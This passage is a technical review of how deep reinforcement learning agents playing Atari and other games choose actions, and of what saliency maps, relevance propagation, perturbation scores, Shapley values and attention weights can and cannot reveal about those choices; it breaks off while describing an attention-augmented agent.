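# Attention weights and policy visualisation as explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents: what interpretability scores can and cannot show

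## How a game-playing agent chooses an action, and what it means to explain the choice

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns the observations into actions. Such networks can play Atari video games from the screen image alone. A typical one has about 1.7 million adjustable weights. Because these weights are set by training rather than by a programmer, nobody can simply look up why the agent moved left.

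Explainable reinforcement learning tries to give reasons for what an agent does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain an agent's overall behaviour, one stretch of play, or a single action. Many of the explanations are pictures. Some are heatmaps of the screen, known as attribution maps or saliency maps. Some display attention weights, which are numbers inside certain networks that set how much information each location passes on. Others chart behaviour across many situations. A few studies condense such pictures into one interpretability score. To judge any of these explanations, it helps to know what the network computes.

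### From screen to action

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and trained it on seven Atari 2600 games. Most later work on Atari builds on this design.

The console produces a colour image of 210 × 160 pixels sixty times a second. A preprocessing step turns the image grey, shrinks it and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels. The crop is square because the team's graphics-card code accepted only square images. A single image does not show which way a ball is moving, so the program stacks the four most recent processed frames into a block of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers, called the frame stack. The agent picks a new action only on every fourth frame of the game and repeats it in between, so the stack reaches back about a fifth of a second, and the network receives nothing older.

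The block then passes through convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes at each position how strongly the patch underneath matches each filter. The enlarged DQN of 2015, whose exact sizes appear in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), has three such layers:

| Layer | Filters | Filter size | Step between positions | Output grid |
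|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8 × 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 |
| 2 | 64 | 4 × 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 |
| 3 | 64 | 3 × 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 |

Next, a layer of 512 units combines all 3,136 numbers from the last grid, and an output layer produces one number, called a Q-value, for each action the game allows. The agent normally takes the action with the largest Q-value. When Mnih and colleagues measured the agent's scores, however, they made it act at random on 5% of steps. No picture of the network can explain those actions, because the network did not choose them.

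A second family of agents, called actor-critic, has different outputs. In the version described in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016), the same layers feed both an actor and a critic. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the agent draws its move from those probabilities. The critic gives a single number estimating how good the present situation is. Anyone who makes a heatmap for such an agent has to decide which of the two outputs it is for.

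These designs are old for the field, but researchers still use them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prints code for a network with the same three layers described above. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) complain that the 84 × 84 format has become an unexamined standard. Procgen, a newer set of games with new levels generated by a program, uses 64 × 64 colour images and no frame stack.

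### Q-values, state values and advantages

The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into a choice of action. The reward in an Atari game is the change in score. DQN clips it during training to +1, 0 or −1, so large and small bonuses give the agent the same reward. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

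The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the return to expect from state s before fixing the action, which makes it the average of the Q-values, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each action. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Take an invented moment in Pong, with three possible moves.

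| Action | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.36 |
| Stay | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.16 |
| Down | 0.5 | 1.6 | +0.24 |

The state value is 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.36. (A DQN agent that always takes the best action has a state value of 1.6 here, so its best action has an advantage of zero.) Suppose the opponent's paddle gets stuck in a corner, which adds 0.5 to the Q-value of all three moves. The state value also rises by 0.5, so the advantages do not change, and "down" is still the best move by the same margin.

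Explaining an action's Q-value may not explain why the agent chose that action. A heatmap of the Q-value for "down" would correctly highlight the opponent's paddle, because the paddle affects that value, but the paddle has no bearing on why the agent prefers down to up. The Q-value combines how good the state is with how much better the action is than the alternatives, and the first part can be far larger. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) report that for an agent trained on the submarine game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the best action and the runner-up was about 0.04.

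Two heatmaps of the same agent at the same moment can differ and both be correct, because they can explain different outputs. Wang and colleagues built a network that computes the state value and the advantages in separate branches, and they drew a heatmap for each on the racing game Enduro. The state-value map was bright on the score display and along the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was nearly blank when the road ahead was clear and bright when a car was directly in front. Trumpp and colleagues found a similar difference in the Procgen shooting game Starpilot, where maps for the state value covered large parts of the scene. Maps for the action probabilities were more local, and at higher resolution those from one of the two network designs focused more narrowly on the agent's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles.

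### How much of the screen one unit covers

There is a spatial complication as well. The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can affect its value, and it grows from layer to layer. Trumpp and colleagues give the standard recursion. If layer l has filters of width k and moves them s positions at a time, then

r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) · j_(l−1) and j_l = j_(l−1) · s_l

where r is the width of the receptive field and j is the distance, in screen pixels, between neighbouring units. Both start at 1. For the DQN layers above this gives:

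- layer 1: r = 1 + 7 × 1 = 8 pixels, j = 4
- layer 2: r = 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels, j = 8
- layer 3: r = 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels, j = 8

A unit in the last 7 × 7 grid combines information from a patch 36 pixels wide, or 43% of the width of the screen, in all four frames. Neighbouring patches overlap heavily, so a ball in the middle of the screen lies inside the receptive fields of 25 of the 49 grid positions. Every unit in the next layer receives information from the whole screen. Trumpp and colleagues calculate that the last convolutional layer of Impala, the image encoder common in Procgen work, has a receptive field of 141 pixels, more than twice the width of the 64-pixel screen.

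A cell in a deep grid therefore depends on a wide region of the screen, and a high number in the top-left cell may reflect something well away from the corner. Treating the cell as a place on the screen is a mistake, though a less serious one than the width of its receptive field suggests, because the pixels in the field do not count equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a central pixel reaches the cell by many paths through the network and an outer pixel by few. They proved that in many cases a pixel's influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve. The region that matters grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to that number. Their proof concerns deep stacks, so it is at best a rough guide to the three layers of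 DQN.

### Decisions in sequence

Most heatmap methods come from research on image classifiers, which label unrelated pictures one at a time, and each label is right or wrong. An agent's current state, however, results from its earlier actions, and, as *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) stresses, the agent is maximising a reward signal rather than producing a correct answer. If a classifier labels a photo "dog", a person can at least outline the dog and compare it with the heatmap, but it is much less obvious which part of the screen should count as the reason for moving a paddle down.

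In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) describe an agent that must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour. If the agent goes right, the best explanation may be that it picked up the blue key some time ago and the blue lock is on the right. They object that heatmaps explain an action only by the current input and leave out plans, goals and outside events.

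The objection is sound, but it needs some care for a plain DQN, which has no memory beyond the frame stack. If no trace of the key remains in those frames, the key cannot influence the next move, so a heatmap can omit it without missing any part of the computation. The heatmap does not show why the pixels it highlights came to matter, which depends on the rewards the agent received in training. A recurrent network carries information from step to step, so an agent that uses one can act because of a screen that is long gone.

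Delayed rewards add another difficulty. Mnih and colleagues noted in their 2013 paper that feedback on an action may arrive only after thousands of time steps. In the simplest form of Q-learning, a reward directly changes the value of only the action that led to it. The values of earlier actions change indirectly, over many updates, as the algorithm adjusts each estimate towards the one that follows it. A Q-value therefore depends on a long chain of estimates, most of them about situations that are not on the screen.

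"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) shows how the agent's predicted value changed during a short stretch of Seaquest. The value jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen, peaked when the agent's torpedo was about to hit it, and fell back to roughly its old level once the enemy was gone. A heatmap drawn at the peak could mark the torpedo and the enemy, but it could not mark the reason for the peak, which is the points the agent was about to gain, because no pixels show them.

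### Three claims from one picture

In the game Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys bricks from above. Imagine a heatmap of a trained agent with a bright patch on a half-finished tunnel. People use a picture like this to support at least three different claims:

- Sensitivity: the network's output changes if these pixels change.
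- Representation: somewhere inside the network there is a pattern of activity that stands for "tunnel".
- Strategy: the agent aims the ball at tunnels.

Only the sensitivity claim is close to what a heatmap measures, and only for the kind of change that the method makes to the pixels. The representation claim needs more evidence, because the same pixels can belong to several concepts. The bright patch covers a tunnel, but it also covers a gap at a certain height, the edge of some bricks, and a spot where the ball often was during training. To find out which of these the network represents, one has to look inside it or change one of them while holding the others fixed. The strategy claim does not follow from the representation claim, since a network could represent tunnels and never steer towards one. It concerns behaviour over many frames, so in Saulières's terms it is a claim about the policy,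 whereas the heatmap is computed for a single action in a single state.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used heatmaps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour. The 11 papers made 46 such claims. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to show what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of what the agent had learned or was doing. Only three of the claims were accompanied by further or more direct experimental evidence.

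Some of the claims could not have been tested even in principle. One was that the agent noticed a diver and misunderstood it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would count against "misunderstanding". They propose writing every claim in a fixed form: a named set of objects is salient, hence the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The claim about the tunnel becomes that the bricks are salient, hence the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to send the ball there. Each part of a claim in this form can be false even if the other parts are true.

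### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a short program finds the ball and paddles on a Pong screen and paints them red, without using the agent's network. Its pictures would look like excellent explanations of the agent's choices, even if the agent played at random.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The red paint is plausible but not at all faithful. The distinction was drawn for language software but also applies to images, and Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, use it for attribution maps of medical and everyday pictures. Training a classifier on noisy images tends to produce maps that look better to people, but by their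 measure the maps were not generally more faithful.

A heatmap can also look wrong but correctly show what the agent is using. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added pixels to the Atari screen that encoded the move an expert would most likely make. The agent learned to use these pixels and played well, and its heatmap highlighted them. To a viewer who expects the agent to watch the ball, this heatmap looks broken, and the researchers would have lost useful evidence if they had discarded maps that looked odd.

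Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also distrust tests of whether people perform better at a task with the explanation than without it. Their counterexample is a made-up system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the markings had nothing to do with how it decided.

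Another problem with heatmaps is that they give each part of the input its own number. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this assumes the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. It clearly fails for the frame stack. The ball's direction in Pong is a relation between its positions in different frames, so no single frame contains part of it.

Heatmaps may still be useful even if they are not perfectly faithful. An explanation simpler than the network must leave something out, so a long enough search will find an input where the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg think that probably no method will ever meet a strict standard of faithfulness. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between tasks and between kinds of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view for explanations of language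 models. For a game-playing agent, a heatmap method might be good enough for Pong but poor for Seaquest, or reliable while a ball is in flight but misleading just after a point.

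## Attribution maps: scoring the parts of the screen

An attribution map scores each part of the screen for its importance to one output of the network, such as the Q-value of "down". *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) divides the methods into three groups. Gradient methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Propagation methods trace the output back through the layers and divide it among the inputs. Perturbation methods alter part of the screen, run the network again and compare the results. They need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they also work for an agent whose weights are secret.

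### Gradients

Near any given screen s₀, a straight-line formula approximates the network's Q-value for an action a:

Q(s, a) ≈ wᵀs + b, with w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

The vector w has one entry per pixel. A large entry means a slight change in that pixel's brightness would have a comparatively large effect on the Q-value. One backward pass through the network gives all the entries. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, drew such maps for an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man. Wang and colleagues used the same technique, often called Jacobian saliency, for their Enduro maps.

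A derivative describes the effect of only very small changes, but a ball is either on the screen or not. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) point out that following the gradient tends to turn a screen into something no game would display. They also criticise Jacobian maps as generally poor, but they judged the maps by eye, so this criticism is about plausibility. A variant called SmoothGrad makes the maps less speckled by averaging the gradients from several copies of the screen, each with random noise added. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used 20 noisy copies per screen in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

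Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each filter k in that layer produces a small grid of activations, Lᵏ. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, adapted the method to an actor-critic agent. Let hᵃ be the actor's raw score for action a, before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of hᵃ over the Z positions in each grid, which gives one weight per filter, and then adds up the grids using those weights:

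αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂hᵃ/∂Lᵏᵢⱼ

map = ELU(Σₖ αₖLᵏ)

The original Grad-CAM ends with ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero. Weitkamp and colleagues replaced it with ELU, which squeezes negative totals into the range from −1 to 0, because ReLU can get stuck at zero. The program then stretches the result to the size of the screen, from 7 × 7 cells to 84 × 84 pixels with the DQN layers, so the smooth blobs suggest finer detail than the method has.

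In the shooting game BeamRider, the player has three torpedoes, shown in the top right corner of the screen. Weitkamp and colleagues found that their map was bright on this display even when the agent chose an action that does not fire a torpedo. The map shows that the display affects the raw score of the chosen action, but it does not show whether the display affects the scores of the other actions just as much.

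### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to hand back, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit k holds some relevance Rₖ. It got its value from the units below it, each of which contributed its activation aⱼ times the connecting weight wⱼₖ. In the version common in Atari studies, the unit's relevance goes back to those units in proportion to their positive contributions:

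Rⱼ = Σₖ [(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺] Rₖ

The ⁺ sign means that negative values become zero. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2, 1 and −1 from three units in the layer below, those units get relevance 4, 2 and 0. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output they explain, which is not true of plain gradients.

Black pixels cause trouble because their value is zero. They contribute nothing, so they get no relevance, and the background of many Atari games is black. The researchers behind *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) therefore used a different rule for the first layer of their DQN agents. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values:

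Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ² / Σₕwₕⱼ²) Rⱼ

This lets black pixels receive relevance, but a first-layer unit now divides its relevance among the pixels in its patch in the same way whatever the patch shows.

LRP maps also tend to be scattered, because every unit with a positive contribution gets a share of the relevance. In *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Huber, Schiller and André proposed a version that follows only the most relevant units in each convolutional layer, according to the survey *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The resulting maps highlight fewer areas, but only because the method leaves out contributions that the network still used.

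Beylier and colleagues turned LRP maps into numbers comparable between agents. They added up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averaged the totals over 50 screens. In Breakout, about 60% of the relevance went to the bricks for DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, but only about 20% for two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO. When the team changed the colour of the bricks, the scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell almost to zero, while the other agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display made no measurable difference to any of them. These tests are much better evidence for the maps than how the maps look, although they support the totals per object rather than the fine detail.

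### Changing the screen and running the network again

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion. A program covers a small square of the screen with one colour, usually black, and runs the network on the altered image I′. The drop in the Q-value is the score of the square:

S = q(I) − q(I′)

The program then moves the square along until it has covered the whole screen. Greydanus and colleagues object that a square of constant colour adds edges and colours of its own, so the network may react to the square as well as to the loss of what it covers. They use a blur instead. To perturb the area around pixel (i, j), they mix the frame I with a blurred copy of it, A(I):

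Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A(I) ⊙ M

Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and M is a soft round spot that is close to 1 at (i, j) and fades to 0 over some 10 to 15 pixels. Blurring the ball in Pong smears it out, which makes the agent less certain of its position. The score is half the squared change in the actor's raw scores:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

In this formula, π(I) is the list of raw scores for all the actions. Greydanus and colleagues also tried the probabilities, but the raw scores gave sharper maps. Their second map uses half the squared change in the critic's value estimate. They compute a score at every fifth pixel, which takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame on their 80 × 80 screens. Huber, Limmer and André use the list of all Q-values as π(I) for a DQN agent.

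The formula measures change across the whole list, not just in the entry for the action the agent took. Squaring removes the direction of the change, so a patch that supports the chosen action can get the same score as one that counts against it.

Dark patches on a blur map can also be misread. Greydanus and colleagues looked at a strong Pong agent as the ball approached its paddle. The map was bright on the agent's own paddle and almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the completely predictable movement of the ball and the opponent. That may be right, but the method blurs only the newest frame, and this agent had a recurrent network that could remember earlier ones. If the agent could already predict the ball's path from those frames, blurring the ball in one frame removed hardly any information. The low score shows that the agent could manage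 without those pixels at that moment, but not that it ignored the ball.

RISE, a method for image classifiers, and LIME, a method for classifiers of any kind, hide many parts of the screen at once. RISE multiplies the screen by N random masks Mᵢ, each made from a coarse grid in which every cell stays visible with probability p. The score of a pixel λ is roughly the average Q-value over the masks that left it visible:

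S(λ) = (1/(pN)) Σᵢ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

LIME divides the screen into patches of similar colour. It blacks out many combinations of patches and records the agent's output for each. Then it fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, to predict the output based on which patches are visible, giving more weight to the images closest to the original. Each patch's score is its coefficient in this model.

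### Removing whole objects

A player of Ms. Pac-Man thinks about ghosts and pellets, and a pixel map of the game is hard to read. Iyer and colleagues score objects instead. A program slides a small picture of each object, such as a ghost, across the screen and marks where it matches. It then paints over one object at a time with the background colour and compares the Q-values of the chosen action:

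w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where sₒ is the screen without object o. A positive w marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected return, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. The cost depends on the number of objects rather than the number of pixels, so a map takes only a few runs of the network.

The words "good" and "bad" describe how an object affects the agent's prospects, which may not explain the agent's move. As with the stuck paddle in the Pong example, a ghost that lowers the Q-value of every direction equally is a bad object but gives Ms. Pac-Man no reason to prefer one direction.

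### Scoring the choice instead of the value

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a method to leave out features of this kind. Their main example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing white, moves a bishop to trap black's rook and queen. White's queen takes no part in the trap, but removing it from the board makes white's prospects much worse whatever move white makes, so both the blur score and the object score mark it as important.

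Their method is called SARFA, for "specific and relevant feature attribution". It takes the agent's best action â and compares the original state s with a perturbed state s′:

1. Turn the Q-values into shares with a softmax: P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b).
2. Compute how much the share of the chosen action falls: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).
3. Apply a softmax to the other actions alone, before and after the perturbation, and measure how far the two results differ. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when they are identical.
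4. Convert D into a similarity: K = 1/(1 + D).
5. Take the harmonic mean of the two: S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a feature is supposed to score highly only if removing it weakens the chosen action and has little effect on the balance among the other actions.

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and a perturbation raises them to 3, 2 and 1. The blur method's score is ½(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5. SARFA applies a softmax to the Q-values, which gives about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) both before and after the perturbation, because adding a constant to every Q-value does not change the result. Δp is therefore 0, and so is the SARFA score.

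The blur score measures how much this part of the screen affects the agent's estimates of its future reward, while SARFA measures how much it contributes to the agent's preference for this action over the others. Here the perturbed feature has a large effect on the reward estimates but none on the agent's choice. The table adds two more perturbations of the same state, along with the object formula.

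| Q-values after the perturbation | Object score w | Blur score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1): all rise together | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 0): the top two swap | +1 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| (2, 1, 2): the worst action catches up | 0 | 2.0 | 0.36 |

The blur method ranks the perturbation that reverses the agent's decision below the one that leaves it unchanged, which is the wrong order for explaining why the agent chose its action.

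The last row is harder to judge. It resembles another feature of the chess position, a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move more attractive. Puri and colleagues say the pawn is irrelevant to the move Stockfish played and should not be salient. Yet an explanation of why Stockfish preferred its move to the other one should mention the pawn. SARFA does not resolve this disagreement, since in the example K lowers the score only from 0.39 to 0.36.

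Three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. Puri and colleagues chose the harmonic mean partly because it matched these marks better than the average, the geometric mean or the minimum did. This shows agreement with human players, but the program may have found its move in another way.

SARFA also depends on the units of the Q-values. If Stockfish counted in hundredths of a pawn instead of whole pawns, the softmax probabilities would be far more extreme and the map would change, although the program would play the same moves. If an agent had two actions whose Q-values differed by 0.04, a gap typical of Seaquest, a perturbation that swapped those values would reverse the decision but get a SARFA score of only about 0.04. Scores are therefore easier to compare within one map than between games.

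### Masks that preserve reward

One can also train a second network to find the important pixels. It takes the screen s as input and produces a mask m, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The agent then receives the screen multiplied by the mask. A method called SSINet trains the second network to hide as much of the screen as possible while the agent still takes nearly the same action.

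Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this preserves the wrong thing. Agents learn to collect reward, and steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid the same collision. Their mask has to preserve the reward R instead of the action. Training maximises

J = E[−(R(s, π(s)) − R(s, π(s ⊙ m)))²] − α‖m‖₁

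The first term penalises any difference between the reward on the full screen and the reward on the masked one. The second, weighted by α, penalises the total brightness of the mask. Without this second term, a mask that hid nothing would score perfectly. Ordinary gradient descent cannot improve the first term because it is not known how the game's reward depends on the action. The team therefore trains the mask by reinforcement learning, in one-step episodes.

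They compared the two principles in Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards speed and keeping to the right-hand side of the lane. The action-preserving mask highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line. The reward-preserving mask highlighted mostly the right white line. When they deleted the yellow line, the agent earned about as much reward as before, but when they deleted the right white line, its reward fell sharply. They conclude that attention to the yellow line is redundant.

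The agent doesn't need the yellow line to earn its reward, but measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest that the line helps determine exactly how the agent steers. When they painted two extra yellow lines on the road, the agent's actions on masked screens came closer to its actions on full ones. A map of what drives the agent's actions should therefore include the line. Yang and colleagues accept that action-preserving masks help people predict what an agent will do, and they compare the features in their own masks to a safety boundary.

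The two kinds of mask were harder to tell apart on Atari. In Enduro, the agent averaged 2,802 points when it played through reward-preserving masks and 2,755 through action-preserving masks. Atari games also give no reward on most frames, so a mask can often hide a lot without changing the immediate reward. A multi-step version of the method, which the team demonstrated over ten steps, reduces this problem.

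### Shapley values

Removing one feature at a time fails when two features carry the same information. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe a self-driving vehicle that reads road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles. Suppose the vehicle turns right if it sees either the right arrow or the 10, and picks a direction at random if it sees neither. Hiding only the arrow or only the distance changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time method gives both a score of zero, even though together they fully determine the turn.

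Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by revealing the features one after another, in every possible order. The credit of a feature is the average change at the moment when it appears. If v(C) is the output when the agent knows only the set of features C, and there are n features in all, the credit of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

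where the sum runs over all sets C that do not contain i. For the vehicle, whichever feature comes first raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.25. The credits add up to the total change of 0.5.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only way to share credit that satisfies four conditions. The credits must add up to the total change. Features that always contribute equally must get equal credit, and a feature that never changes anything must get none. If two games are added together, each feature's credits must add too. The proof does not specify which output v should be or how the agent would act without some of its features.

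For the choice of output, Beechey and colleagues separate three things that one might want to explain:

- Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a certain action.
- The outcome is the return that the agent can in fact expect. To find the contribution of a feature, one imagines the agent acting without it in this state and normally in all others.
- A prediction is someone's estimate of the return, such as the critic's. Hiding a feature changes the estimate but not what the agent does.

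In the vehicle example, each move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the expected return is 8 either way. The arrow therefore gets credit for behaviour but none for outcome. At the second junction, the correct turn returns 9, and a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map for −1. Without the arrow, the vehicle would have to guess and would average 4, so the arrow gets 5 points of outcome credit. The distance may get no credit for behaviour or outcome, but it could still help an observer predict the return.

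In these terms, a heatmap of the critic's value explains a prediction. Beechey and colleagues found that earlier uses of Shapley values for agents did not explain outcomes.

There are two common ways to handle the missing features. The conditional approach averages over the states the agent visits that match the known features. The marginal approach fills in values from randomly chosen states, whether or not they fit the known features. For example, suppose a vehicle's network uses only the arrow, and the vehicle meets the signs "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles" equally often. The table shows the probability of turning right at the first sign and the resulting credit.

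| Approach | Arrow known | Distance known | Neither known | Credit for arrow | Credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The conditional approach gives the distance half the credit because anyone who sees "10 miles" can infer the arrow, even though the network never uses the distance. The marginal approach gives the distance no credit, but it requires feeding the network signs that do not exist, such as "left, 10 miles". Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach because an agent's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. For the narrower question of what the network computes, the marginal approach gives the correct answer in this case.

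The amount of computation is a serious obstacle, because n features give 2ⁿ sets to evaluate. An 84 × 84 Atari screen has 7,056 pixel positions, and if each one is a feature, the number of sets has more than 2,000 digits.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduced an approximation called FastSVERL. One network learns to predict what the agent would do with some of its features hidden. A second network learns to produce the credits directly by fitting them to the first network's predictions for random sets of features. A final correction spreads any remainder evenly so that the credits add up.

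They tested it on the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a small version with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate the exact values, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training took about the same number of updates in versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Nobody can compute the exact values at that size, so a low training error there means that the second network reproduces the credits implied by the first, which may themselves be wrong. One sample explanation looked sensible, giving no credit to rows of the board that the agent had not yet used. But 36 features are far fewer than the pixels of a screen, and Beechey and Şimşek note that in large state spaces an agent's recorded experience covers only a sparse sample of the states it could visit.

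### What an absent feature looks like

To say how much a feature matters, one has to compare the screen with a version in which the feature is missing or different. Each method makes its own assumption about that version:

| Method | What stands in for the feature |
|---|---|
| Gradients | The same pixel, very slightly brighter or darker |
| LRP with the positive-contribution rule | An input of zero |
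| Occlusion, RISE, LIME and learned masks | Usually black, or a darkened copy |
| Blur | A smeared copy of the same area |
| Object masking | The background colour |
| Shapley values | An average over other states |

SARFA is only a scoring rule, so it takes on the assumptions of the perturbation used with it. Puri and colleagues used blur for Atari and removed pieces in chess. Removing a piece can make some moves illegal, so they compare only the moves that are legal both with and without the piece. The piece that makes the move therefore has no natural score, because the move is impossible without it.

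Any replacement for the original pixels makes some scores misleading. Blurring an area of uniform colour leaves it unchanged, so the middle of a stretch of empty road always scores zero, even if the agent accelerates because the road is empty. Black squares have the same problem on a black background, and on a light background they look like new objects.

Masking part of an image can itself bias a classifier's predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), covering small parts of photographs made convolutional networks give the wrong label, regardless of which parts were covered. The networks seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask instead of the rest of the picture. LIME explanations made this way were inconsistent and could not be told apart from random ones. In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), covering unimportant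 regions of a scan pushed the model towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. That paper measures the bias by how far the overall mix of predictions shifts when features are removed at random. The same check would work for an agent. If it moves left far more often on randomly masked screens than on normal ones, part of every score comes from the mask.

Painting out an object is harder to interpret in a game than in a photograph, because the object's absence can itself carry information. In Breakout, the screen has no ball between lives, while the game waits for the player to serve. Painting out the ball mid-rally may therefore make the agent respond as if it were time to serve, in which case the score compares two different moments of the game. Painting out the paddle produces a screen that never occurs in the game, and the agent could respond to it in almost any way.

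## Attention weights inside the agent

Some agents contain a layer that computes attention weights at every step of the game, and a researcher can lay these weights over the screen. Unlike attribution maps, they need no stand-in for a missing part of the screen. The weights are part of the calculation that produces the action, which makes them appealing as an explanation. Whether a large weight marks a place that matters for the action depends on what the rest of the network does.

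### Queries, keys and values

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built such a layer into an actor-critic agent and trained it on 57 Atari games. At each step it works as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn one colour frame of 210 × 160 pixels into a grid of 27 × 20 cells, with 128 numbers in each. The last of these layers, a ConvLSTM, has a memory, so a cell can also hold information from earlier frames.
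2. The network splits the 128 numbers of each cell into a key (8 numbers) and a value (120 numbers). It attaches the same 64 fixed numbers, which encode the cell's position, to both.
3. A second memory network, an LSTM close to the output, produces four queries of 72 numbers each. It computes them from its state at the previous step, before anything from the new frame has reached it.
4. Each query q gives every cell i a match score, sᵢ = q · kᵢ, by multiplying the query and the key kᵢ entry by entry and adding up the products.
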